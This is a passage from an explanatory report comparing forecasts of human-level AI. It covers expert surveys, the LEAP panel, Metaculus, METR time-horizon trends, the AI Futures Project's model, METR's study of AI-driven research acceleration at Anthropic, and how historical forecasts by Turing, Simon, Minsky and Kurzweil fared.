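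0.55 × *P*(no disruption) ≤ 0.25

and the chance of no disruption can be at most about 45%. On average, respondents would have to think that a major disruption to science within fifty years is more likely than not. Some of them may think so, but as the main cause of the gap it is hard to believe.

The order of the questions seems a better explanation for the gap. Before AI Impacts asked about FAOL, it asked respondents when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just made that estimate will naturally put FAOL at least that late. The HLMI respondents weren't asked these questions first and may simply have imagined a very capable machine. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some HLMI respondents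 the same preliminary questions. A respondent who takes FAOL to mean that machines have actually replaced workers would also give a later date.

Grace and colleagues made a third estimate by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and extending that rate forward. The median area would reach that level in 19 years. This is closer to the forecast at the time for HLMI (24 years) than for FAOL (93 years), so it supports the earlier date, but only weakly. HLMI requires machines to master every area, so its arrival depends on the slowest ones, and a median gives little information about those.

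Adamczewski's reanalysis treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. He also replaces the mean of the probabilities for each year with their median, the value that half the respondents exceed. The effect on the 2023 results is considerable:

| Treatment of the 2023 answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
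| FAOL alone, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table has 2110 as the 50% year for FAOL, where the paper by Grace and colleagues has 2116.)

The year 2843 comes from using the mean. A sizeable minority of respondents gave FAOL a low probability even for 2500, which holds the mean down although most of the others were nearly certain. The median ignores how extreme that minority is, so it produces a steeper curve, with less time between 20% and 80%, and makes the group look more certain than the mean does. Adamczewski says he chose the median for convenience and has very low confidence that it is the better choice.

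He is moderately confident about combining the two questions. Someone might object that neither group gave the date 2073, and that a summary of two incompatible answers doesn't estimate anything. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines answers from people given fixed years with answers from people given fixed probabilities, although these also differ a good deal. He also worries about what happens when the results stay separate. Among twenty publications citing the 2023 survey, he found seven that gave either date, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. His combined date at least prevents writers from choosing the figure they like. It is less useful for finding out what researchers believe, because the answers on FAOL are so polarised. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents gave probabilities near zero and many others near 100%, so a figure in the middle describes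 few of them.

### A standing panel and an open platform

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects. Many panelists answer more than once, so the institute can tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

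The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results. For this question, AGI is an AI system on commercial sale that meets two conditions:

1. In every occupation that is not mainly physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
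2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists, and in what year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

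The experts' 2050 therefore covers only the worlds in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% gives a plain forecast:

| Year | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it comes from multiplying the median answers to two separate questions, and different people may have given those two answers.

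The question is also about when panelists will say AGI exists, which can differ from when it actually does. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045, but thinks the others will take five more years to agree that it has arrived, should answer 2050. The institute words the question this way so that it can eventually score the answers, since people may never agree on exactly when AGI arrived.

This kind of wording has already caused confusion. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. It first reported the average answer, 23%, as though it were the probability of rapid progress. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone might think rapid progress is 23% likely and still expect almost no panelists to choose "rapid",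 because slower progress is more likely. The institute corrected its wording, according to a note attached to its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question is less likely to cause this confusion because respondents give a probability directly.

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time. It has two long-running questions about AGI, each based on a list of tests. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, do well on a reading-comprehension test and the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn to play an old Atari game. The "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it, answer exam questions across many subjects, solve programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a model car from instructions.

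In late July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for the weaker target, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900. Sarma and colleagues report that these forecasts have gone from about fifty years away to about five, even for the version that includes robotics.

Assembling a model car demands much less than doing every physical job, so a system could meet the stronger Metaculus target years before HLMI. The comparison with LEAP is less clear, because LEAP requires nothing physical but does require a system to beat very good professionals in every office occupation, at a limited cost. Someone who thinks that tests and paid work demand different abilities could accept both the 2032 and 2050 forecasts.

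### Who is missing, and how old the answers are

AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies. These companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds people to survey, so their staff don't receive invitations. This probably makes the survey's published forecast dates later than they would otherwise be. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, in which the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth in AI's abilities.

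A survey by the AI company Anthropic is consistent with this. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, think AI could do at least four fifths of their current work by then. The survey compares staff with the general public, so it does not measure how far company researchers differ from the academics who answer AI Impacts' surveys.

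People at these companies see unreleased systems, which is a reason to give their opinions extra weight, but they may have joined because they already expected fast progress, and many would profit from it. Adding them to the sample would probably change the combined date by only a few years. Suppose they should make up a tenth of the respondents, currently make up none, and are all certain that HLMI will exist by 2042. Including them would raise the average probability for that year from 50% to 55%. The 2023 curve rises by about two percentage points a year around then, so the 50% year would be two or three years earlier.

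The absence of other researchers could shift the date in the opposite direction. AI Impacts recruits at machine learning and general AI venues, but many roboticists publish elsewhere. HLMI includes physical work such as wiring houses and performing surgery. If roboticists are more aware of how difficult this work is for machines, a sample with more of them might give a later date.

The answers are also old by the time people read them. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later. For most of that time the 2023 survey was the newest large one available, and Sarma and colleagues still relied on it in early 2026. If researchers would still give the same number of years from the present, their forecast would now be about 2044 instead of 2042. If they have kept revising their forecasts as they did between 2022 and 2024, it would be earlier than 2042.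 The revisions between rounds have been too uneven, at one year, thirteen years and five years, to show which is the case.

LEAP is quicker, but AI can change noticeably even while a survey is open. One of its questions in spring 2026 was about time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the round opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success on software tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, the research organisation METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for a new model. Panelists who answered in the first week did not have that result.

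### What accounts for the spread

Forecasts in use in 2026 give a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by years ranging from 2028 to 2098. Differences in definition, question wording, who was asked and when all contribute to this range, and most pairs of forecasts differ in several of these at once. For example, Metaculus's 2032 and the LEAP experts' 2050 come from different people answering different questions about different events. A few comparisons come closer to isolating a single factor.

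The two Metaculus questions help show how the definition of human-level AI affects forecasts, because similar crowds answer both on the same platform. The harder list of tests moves the forecast date back by about four years. This may understate the effect of definitions in general, because even the harder list leaves out most physical work.

Wording has a larger effect. Asking about fixed years rather than fixed probabilities changed the 2023 forecast for HLMI by 17 years, even though the definition, population and month were the same. The 69-year difference between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL is also mostly an effect of wording if the two definitions describe the same event, as they nearly do.

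How much forecasts differ between groups depends on which groups are compared. LEAP's experts and superforecasters differed by three years in their answers to the same AGI question. The median forecast for when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the general public. No one has asked a large sample of company researchers the HLMI question, though that comparison would be the most informative.

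Forecasts shifted by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but they don't always change so quickly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its panelists how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that places electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and most people in all groups stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

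Much of the disagreement remains when all four are the same. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers from the same venues an identically worded question about the chance of HLMI within twenty years. About one in seven said 4% or less, and about one in seven said 75% or more. For an argument that depends on HLMI arriving by the early 2040s, which of these researchers is right matters more than which survey is cited.

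## Forecasts from the measured progress of AI systems

The AI researchers who gave HLMI a 4% chance within twenty years had seen the same systems as those who gave it 75%. A forecaster can try to choose between these estimates by measuring how fast systems improve and extending the trend. Moravec and Kurzweil extended the trend in the price of computation, and then had to guess when software would catch up. A trend in what systems can do already reflects improvements in software, but the forecaster still has to decide how well the measured tasks represent human thought in general.

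### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind is in METR's time horizons. METR finds an AI system's horizon roughly as follows:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR estimates how long each task takes them.
2. The AI system attempts the same tasks, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the system's chance of success at each task length.
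4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out, is always much shorter.

In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. Growing from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. In METR's original trend the horizon doubled about every seven months, but recent estimates are closer to four. The horizon would reach a working month in mid-2027 at four months per doubling, or in spring 2028 at seven.

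A forecast also depends on its starting point. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, notes that METR's results correlate well with Anthropic's capability index. From that index, Todd expected Mythos to have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about 6 hours. METR then measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, about half what he expected.

| Starting point in May 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | If one takes 4 months | If one takes 7 months |
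|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% success (Todd's estimate) | 2.1 | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| 16 hours at 50% success (METR) | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success (METR) | 5.8 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |

METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Its collection has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes about 30 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks the system usually completes and some longer ones it usually fails. For a system with a 40-hour horizon, the collection would have no tasks longer than the horizon, so the estimate would depend mainly on the shape of curve METR had chosen. A few badly written tasks could also change the estimate by many hours.

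A horizon of a month would not by itself mean human-level intelligence. METR uses software tasks because it is easy to check whether a program works. It is much harder to check whether a manager has handled a dispute well, and software tasks do not test physical work such as wiring a house. The human times also come from generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A month of work is rarely one long task with a fixed goal, and people spend part of it finding out what the goal should be.

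The other uncertainty is whether the doubling time will stay the same. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, fits several kinds of curve to earlier data on each of four measures of capability and compares how well the curves predict later data. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That was a change of method, so it could have raised the pace once without continuing to raise it. Forecasters who expect the pace to keep rising need a further cause, and they usually cite AI that does AI research.

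### The AI Futures Project's model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion in 2027. The group now forecasts with a quantitative model in which the speed of progress depends on the share of the research that AI systems do.

The forecast's milestones are levels of automation. An automated coder can do all of an AI company's programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do the rest of the research as well. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best ones work without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. TED-AI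 is closer to what most people mean by AGI, while an SAR might be useless outside AI research.

The model's inputs include the number of human researchers, the computing power available for experiments and for training, and how good AI is at each part of the work, including what the group calls research taste, the ability to pick experiments worth running and learn from them. As AI improves at programming and research taste, the company finds better algorithms sooner. It uses them to train a more capable AI, which then does more of the research. The process slows down if good ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and speeds up otherwise.

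A much simpler formula gives an idea of the quantities involved. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows it from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If R&D compute (the computing power used for testing ideas) stays fixed, a company that doubles its research labour, including work done by AI, speeds up software progress by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.5. To double the pace, it would need about 3.5 times as much labour, because researchers who have ideas faster still have to wait for experiments.

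In December 2025 the group published later dates than those in *AI 2027*, and in April 2026 it brought them forward. As late as August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group member who expected the fastest progress, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. In the group's new update on 10 November, every forecaster thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their biggest single reason was a study that METR had published five days earlier.

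### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to see whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They looked at test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

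METR's estimate depends partly on models the public has not seen. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with an earlier model, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased ones. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

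METR then tried to work out what caused the acceleration. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubted that any of them could have sustained it. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

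In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model reported much larger effects, saying on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Under Greenblatt's formula, twelve times the research labour would make software progress nearly four times as fast even with no extra compute, so the polls fit poorly with a doubling. Respondents may be judging by the tasks that AI speeds up most.

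Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to the opening notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Members of METR's team also disagreed with one another, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable motive for withholding them, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

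Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's own statements have been less clear. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic also called a factor of more than 2 plausible in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

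On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had now met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this second claim on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible, but the announcement to investors was partly a forecast.

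### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimates to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. An index growing at 1.9 times its old rate has sped up by 0.9, and adding 80% of that increase to the original rate gives 1.72, which would account for their figure. In *AI 2027*, AI-driven acceleration reaches this level five months later.

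They then estimate the arrival of SAR in several ways:

| Method | What it assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Extending research taste | AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extending reported productivity | Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending levels of automation | Anthropic keeps automating its research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
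| Extending the gain per index point | Each further point on the capabilities index speeds up software research by a growing amount | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model | AI-driven acceleration was 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on about a year of data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason.

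The full model's date of February 2027 needs particular care. The group runs the model many times with different assumptions because nobody knows the right values, and it got this date by keeping only the runs in which AI-driven acceleration had reached 1.7 by November 2026. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given that less than a 4% chance. Keeping only those runs makes sense if the model is basically right and an unlikely set of values turned out to be true. But a result this surprising is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining runs may predict later progress poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the date became later.

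Cotra reasons more simply that if AI has doubled the pace of progress and the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also finds the acceleration unsurprising, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing it for months. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He still puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and points out that a small change in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when it reaches a given level.

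### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but thinks AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives the company a good reason to buy more computing power for testing them. METR's confident finding was about computing power used to train models rather than to test ideas.

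Suppose that AI doubles research labour and the company also doubles its R&D compute. By Greenblatt's formula, the speed of software progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have multiplied it by 1.46, so AI directly accounts for 46% of the extra speed. AI arguably also deserves credit for the new compute, which the company bought because AI had made it useful. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because a company can copy an AI researcher cheaply but has to pay for more chips and wait for manufacturers to make them.

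The share attributed to AI and the size of the acceleration are both uncertain, and together they leave a wide range:

| Overall pace compared with before | AI-driven pace if AI causes 80% of the extra speed | AI-driven pace if AI causes half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 times | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If the figures in the top row are right, Anthropic's progress is about what at least one well-informed forecaster expected, so there is little reason to move SAR to 2027.

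Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while, even if the best systems are not improving any faster. This would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute a large part of the speed-up to faster growth in spending and other inputs, though they do not settle how much of it is due to AI.

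### Shorter horizons in ordinary work

Ramez Naam mainly objects to the measurements. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks their staff give it. From this data, he calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes a generous adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capabilities index and METR's tasks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

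Part of the gap arises because METR's times come from people who are new to a project. But if that accounts for a factor of ten at most, a factor of three or four remains. Real tasks are probably harder in ways that tests leave out, such as having unstated requirements.

A lower starting point alone would delay the forecast date by only a few years. A horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would have to double 9.3 times to reach a working month, which would take until late 2029 if it doubled every four months and until early 2032 if it doubled every seven. Naam argues that the delay will be longer, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, though, and so is the year covered by Anthropic's data.

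His figures are consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic. METR was told that AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions. An assistant that needs checking every 15 minutes could still save a researcher a lot of time. But an SAR has to work without human researchers, so short horizons in real work are a stronger objection to the forecast of SAR in 2027 than to the claim that progress has doubled.

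### What the companies' leaders expect

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and called on companies to slow down. McCandlish was more cautious in November, writing that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend) by March 2028. Such a system might still be worse than the best human researchers, so this milestone is less demanding than SAR, yet the target date is later than the AI Futures Project's forecast. However, OpenAI's target is not a median forecast, and the company may hope to meet it early.

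The calls for a slowdown also affect the forecasts, because the AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial slowdown. If, hypothetically, SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past then, the overall chance is 45%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump opposed it. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, by early December Amodei had published a second essay on what legislation should contain.

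The evidence since the November forecasts is mixed. In *AI #196*, Zvi reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in a form that a computer can check. If the result stands, AI has contributed to mathematics at the highest level. But writing such a proof is about as well specified as a task can be. Zvi found OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less useful.

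### Whether AGI is already here

Some people think the forecasts give dates that are too late because AGI already exists. The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued this in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. By AGI they meant systems that can handle many subjects and kinds of task, including ones they weren't trained for, even if they make many mistakes. The best systems of 2026 plainly meet this definition, but none meets the much stricter definition of HLMI.

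In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He has used the term to mean intelligence as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a human's. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, dislikes the term because he considers human intelligence specialised. He speaks instead of human-level AI, which for him includes understanding the physical world, remembering, reasoning and planning. He doesn't think large language models will lead to it.

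Systems trained mainly on text have improved more than many sceptics expected, which weakens any argument that they must soon stop improving. This progress does less to answer Marcus's point about reliability, because even a system with an 80% horizon of a month would fail at one in five tasks of that length, a failure rate few employers would accept from an accountant.

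## How past forecasts have turned out

People have been forecasting dates for human-level machines since 1950. Many of those dates have passed, so we can check those forecasts, though it is too early to check the ones for 2027 or 2042.

### The founders' forecasts

In the 1950 paper that introduced his test, Alan Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes of questioning. These numbers belong only to the forecast, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, although writers often take them for the pass mark. The test itself is whether interrogators go wrong as often as they do when telling a man from a woman.

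No program had fulfilled Turing's forecast by 2000. The organisers of a 2014 contest claimed that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a teenage boy, had done so, and language models had clearly done so by 2025. Turing's date was therefore between fourteen and twenty-five years too early.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a 1957 talk that machines would come to handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no date, as Muehlhauser (2016) notes in a study of old AI predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy. In the same talk, he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

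Simon's most quoted forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. The forecast is milder in context, because Simon meant what would be technically possible and expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. It still failed, because in 1980 no machine could do most human jobs at any price.

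Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". In the mid-1990s, a generation later, most were still outside it. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. That remark is better known, but Minsky may never have made it.

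Muehlhauser collects the evidence against the quotation. Two histories of AI report that Minsky denied it in writing at the time, and in a later interview he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also describes feats that the robot Shakey could not perform and gets Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Muehlhauser could not find Minsky's rebuttal itself, and people's memories of their own past opinions are unreliable. Still, the quotation is too doubtful to count as a forecast, though the 1967 forecast did fail.

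These men were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, and John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" In Michie's survey of computer scientists in the early 1970s, 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that. By almost any definition of "adult human intelligence", the majority who expected it within fifty years were wrong.

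The claim that researchers have promised human-level AI in every decade is also exaggerated. Muehlhauser thinks the AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured specialists' decisions in one narrow field. The collection of forecasts he examined includes only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992.

### Always twenty years away?

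A handful of famous quotations can't show how forecasters do in general. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which give a date for human-level machines. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had compiled it by searching the literature back to 1950.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecast was a range, the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster named one, and the median expert's answer if the source was a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for AI weaker or stronger than human level, he used that date unchanged. So the database mixes several targets that forecasters now treat separately.

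The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Of the 95 predictions in the paper, 34 put it 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed show a similar cluster. One explanation is that forecasters choose about twenty years because it makes their work seem important but is too far off for anyone to hold them to it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds only weak evidence of the cluster and little evidence that bias causes it.

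Some forecasts of human-level AI have moved later over time, while others have stayed the same or moved earlier. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed 1978, but by 1970 he had moved to the mid-1990s, so his date slipped by more than a year for each year that passed. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999, and AI Impacts' respondents now give an earlier year than they did in 2016.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, rests on a mistake, as Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The comparison used a database column that recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. No column recorded whether the forecaster was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appear on both sides of the comparison because they sometimes gave reasons and sometimes didn't. Sotala (2016) accepts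 the correction in a post with the same title.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but the groups seem to differ a good deal. People who work on general AI expect it soonest, perhaps because they know more about it, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to choose that work.

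Counting the forecasters also overstates the number of independent opinions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in a version of the collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Forecasters may pick dates early enough for the technology to save their own lives. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict that a technology they hope for will arrive just before they can expect to die.

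Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. They subtracted the forecaster's expected year of death from the predicted year of AI. If the law held, most of the differences would be close to zero. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of zero.

If the differences were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about 17% of them, or 9 of the 55, would fall within a ten-year band by chance. The test also favors the law because it counts people who predicted AI just after their death. A simpler count of the same data, which uses one prediction per person and assumes a lifespan of 80 for nearly everyone, gives a similar result: 19 of 46 forecasters expected AI within their lifetime and 27 did not.

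The law could still be true of particular people. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, will turn 81 in 2029, the date he forecast. When he chose that date, a man of his age could expect to live to about 81. That may explain why he would like the forecast to be right, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, because the strength of his argument from the price of computation doesn't depend on his age.

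### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019, so his record is easier to check than most. In 2010 he graded 147 of those for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct because he expected them to come true within a year or two. Together these make up 86% of the total. He rated 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

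Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009, and they rated only a little over 40% as "true" or "weakly true". When he repeated the exercise with about a hundred predictions for 2019, volunteers put roughly a quarter in those two categories and rated about half as plainly false.

Kurzweil's allowance for near misses accounts for only 12 predictions' worth of the difference. A larger cause is probably that many predictions are about what people will commonly do, and a grader can be strict or lenient about "commonly". For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Good dictation software existed by then, but few people wrote with it. A grader who cares about daily life will mark the prediction wrong, though one more interested in what engineers could build might give partial credit.

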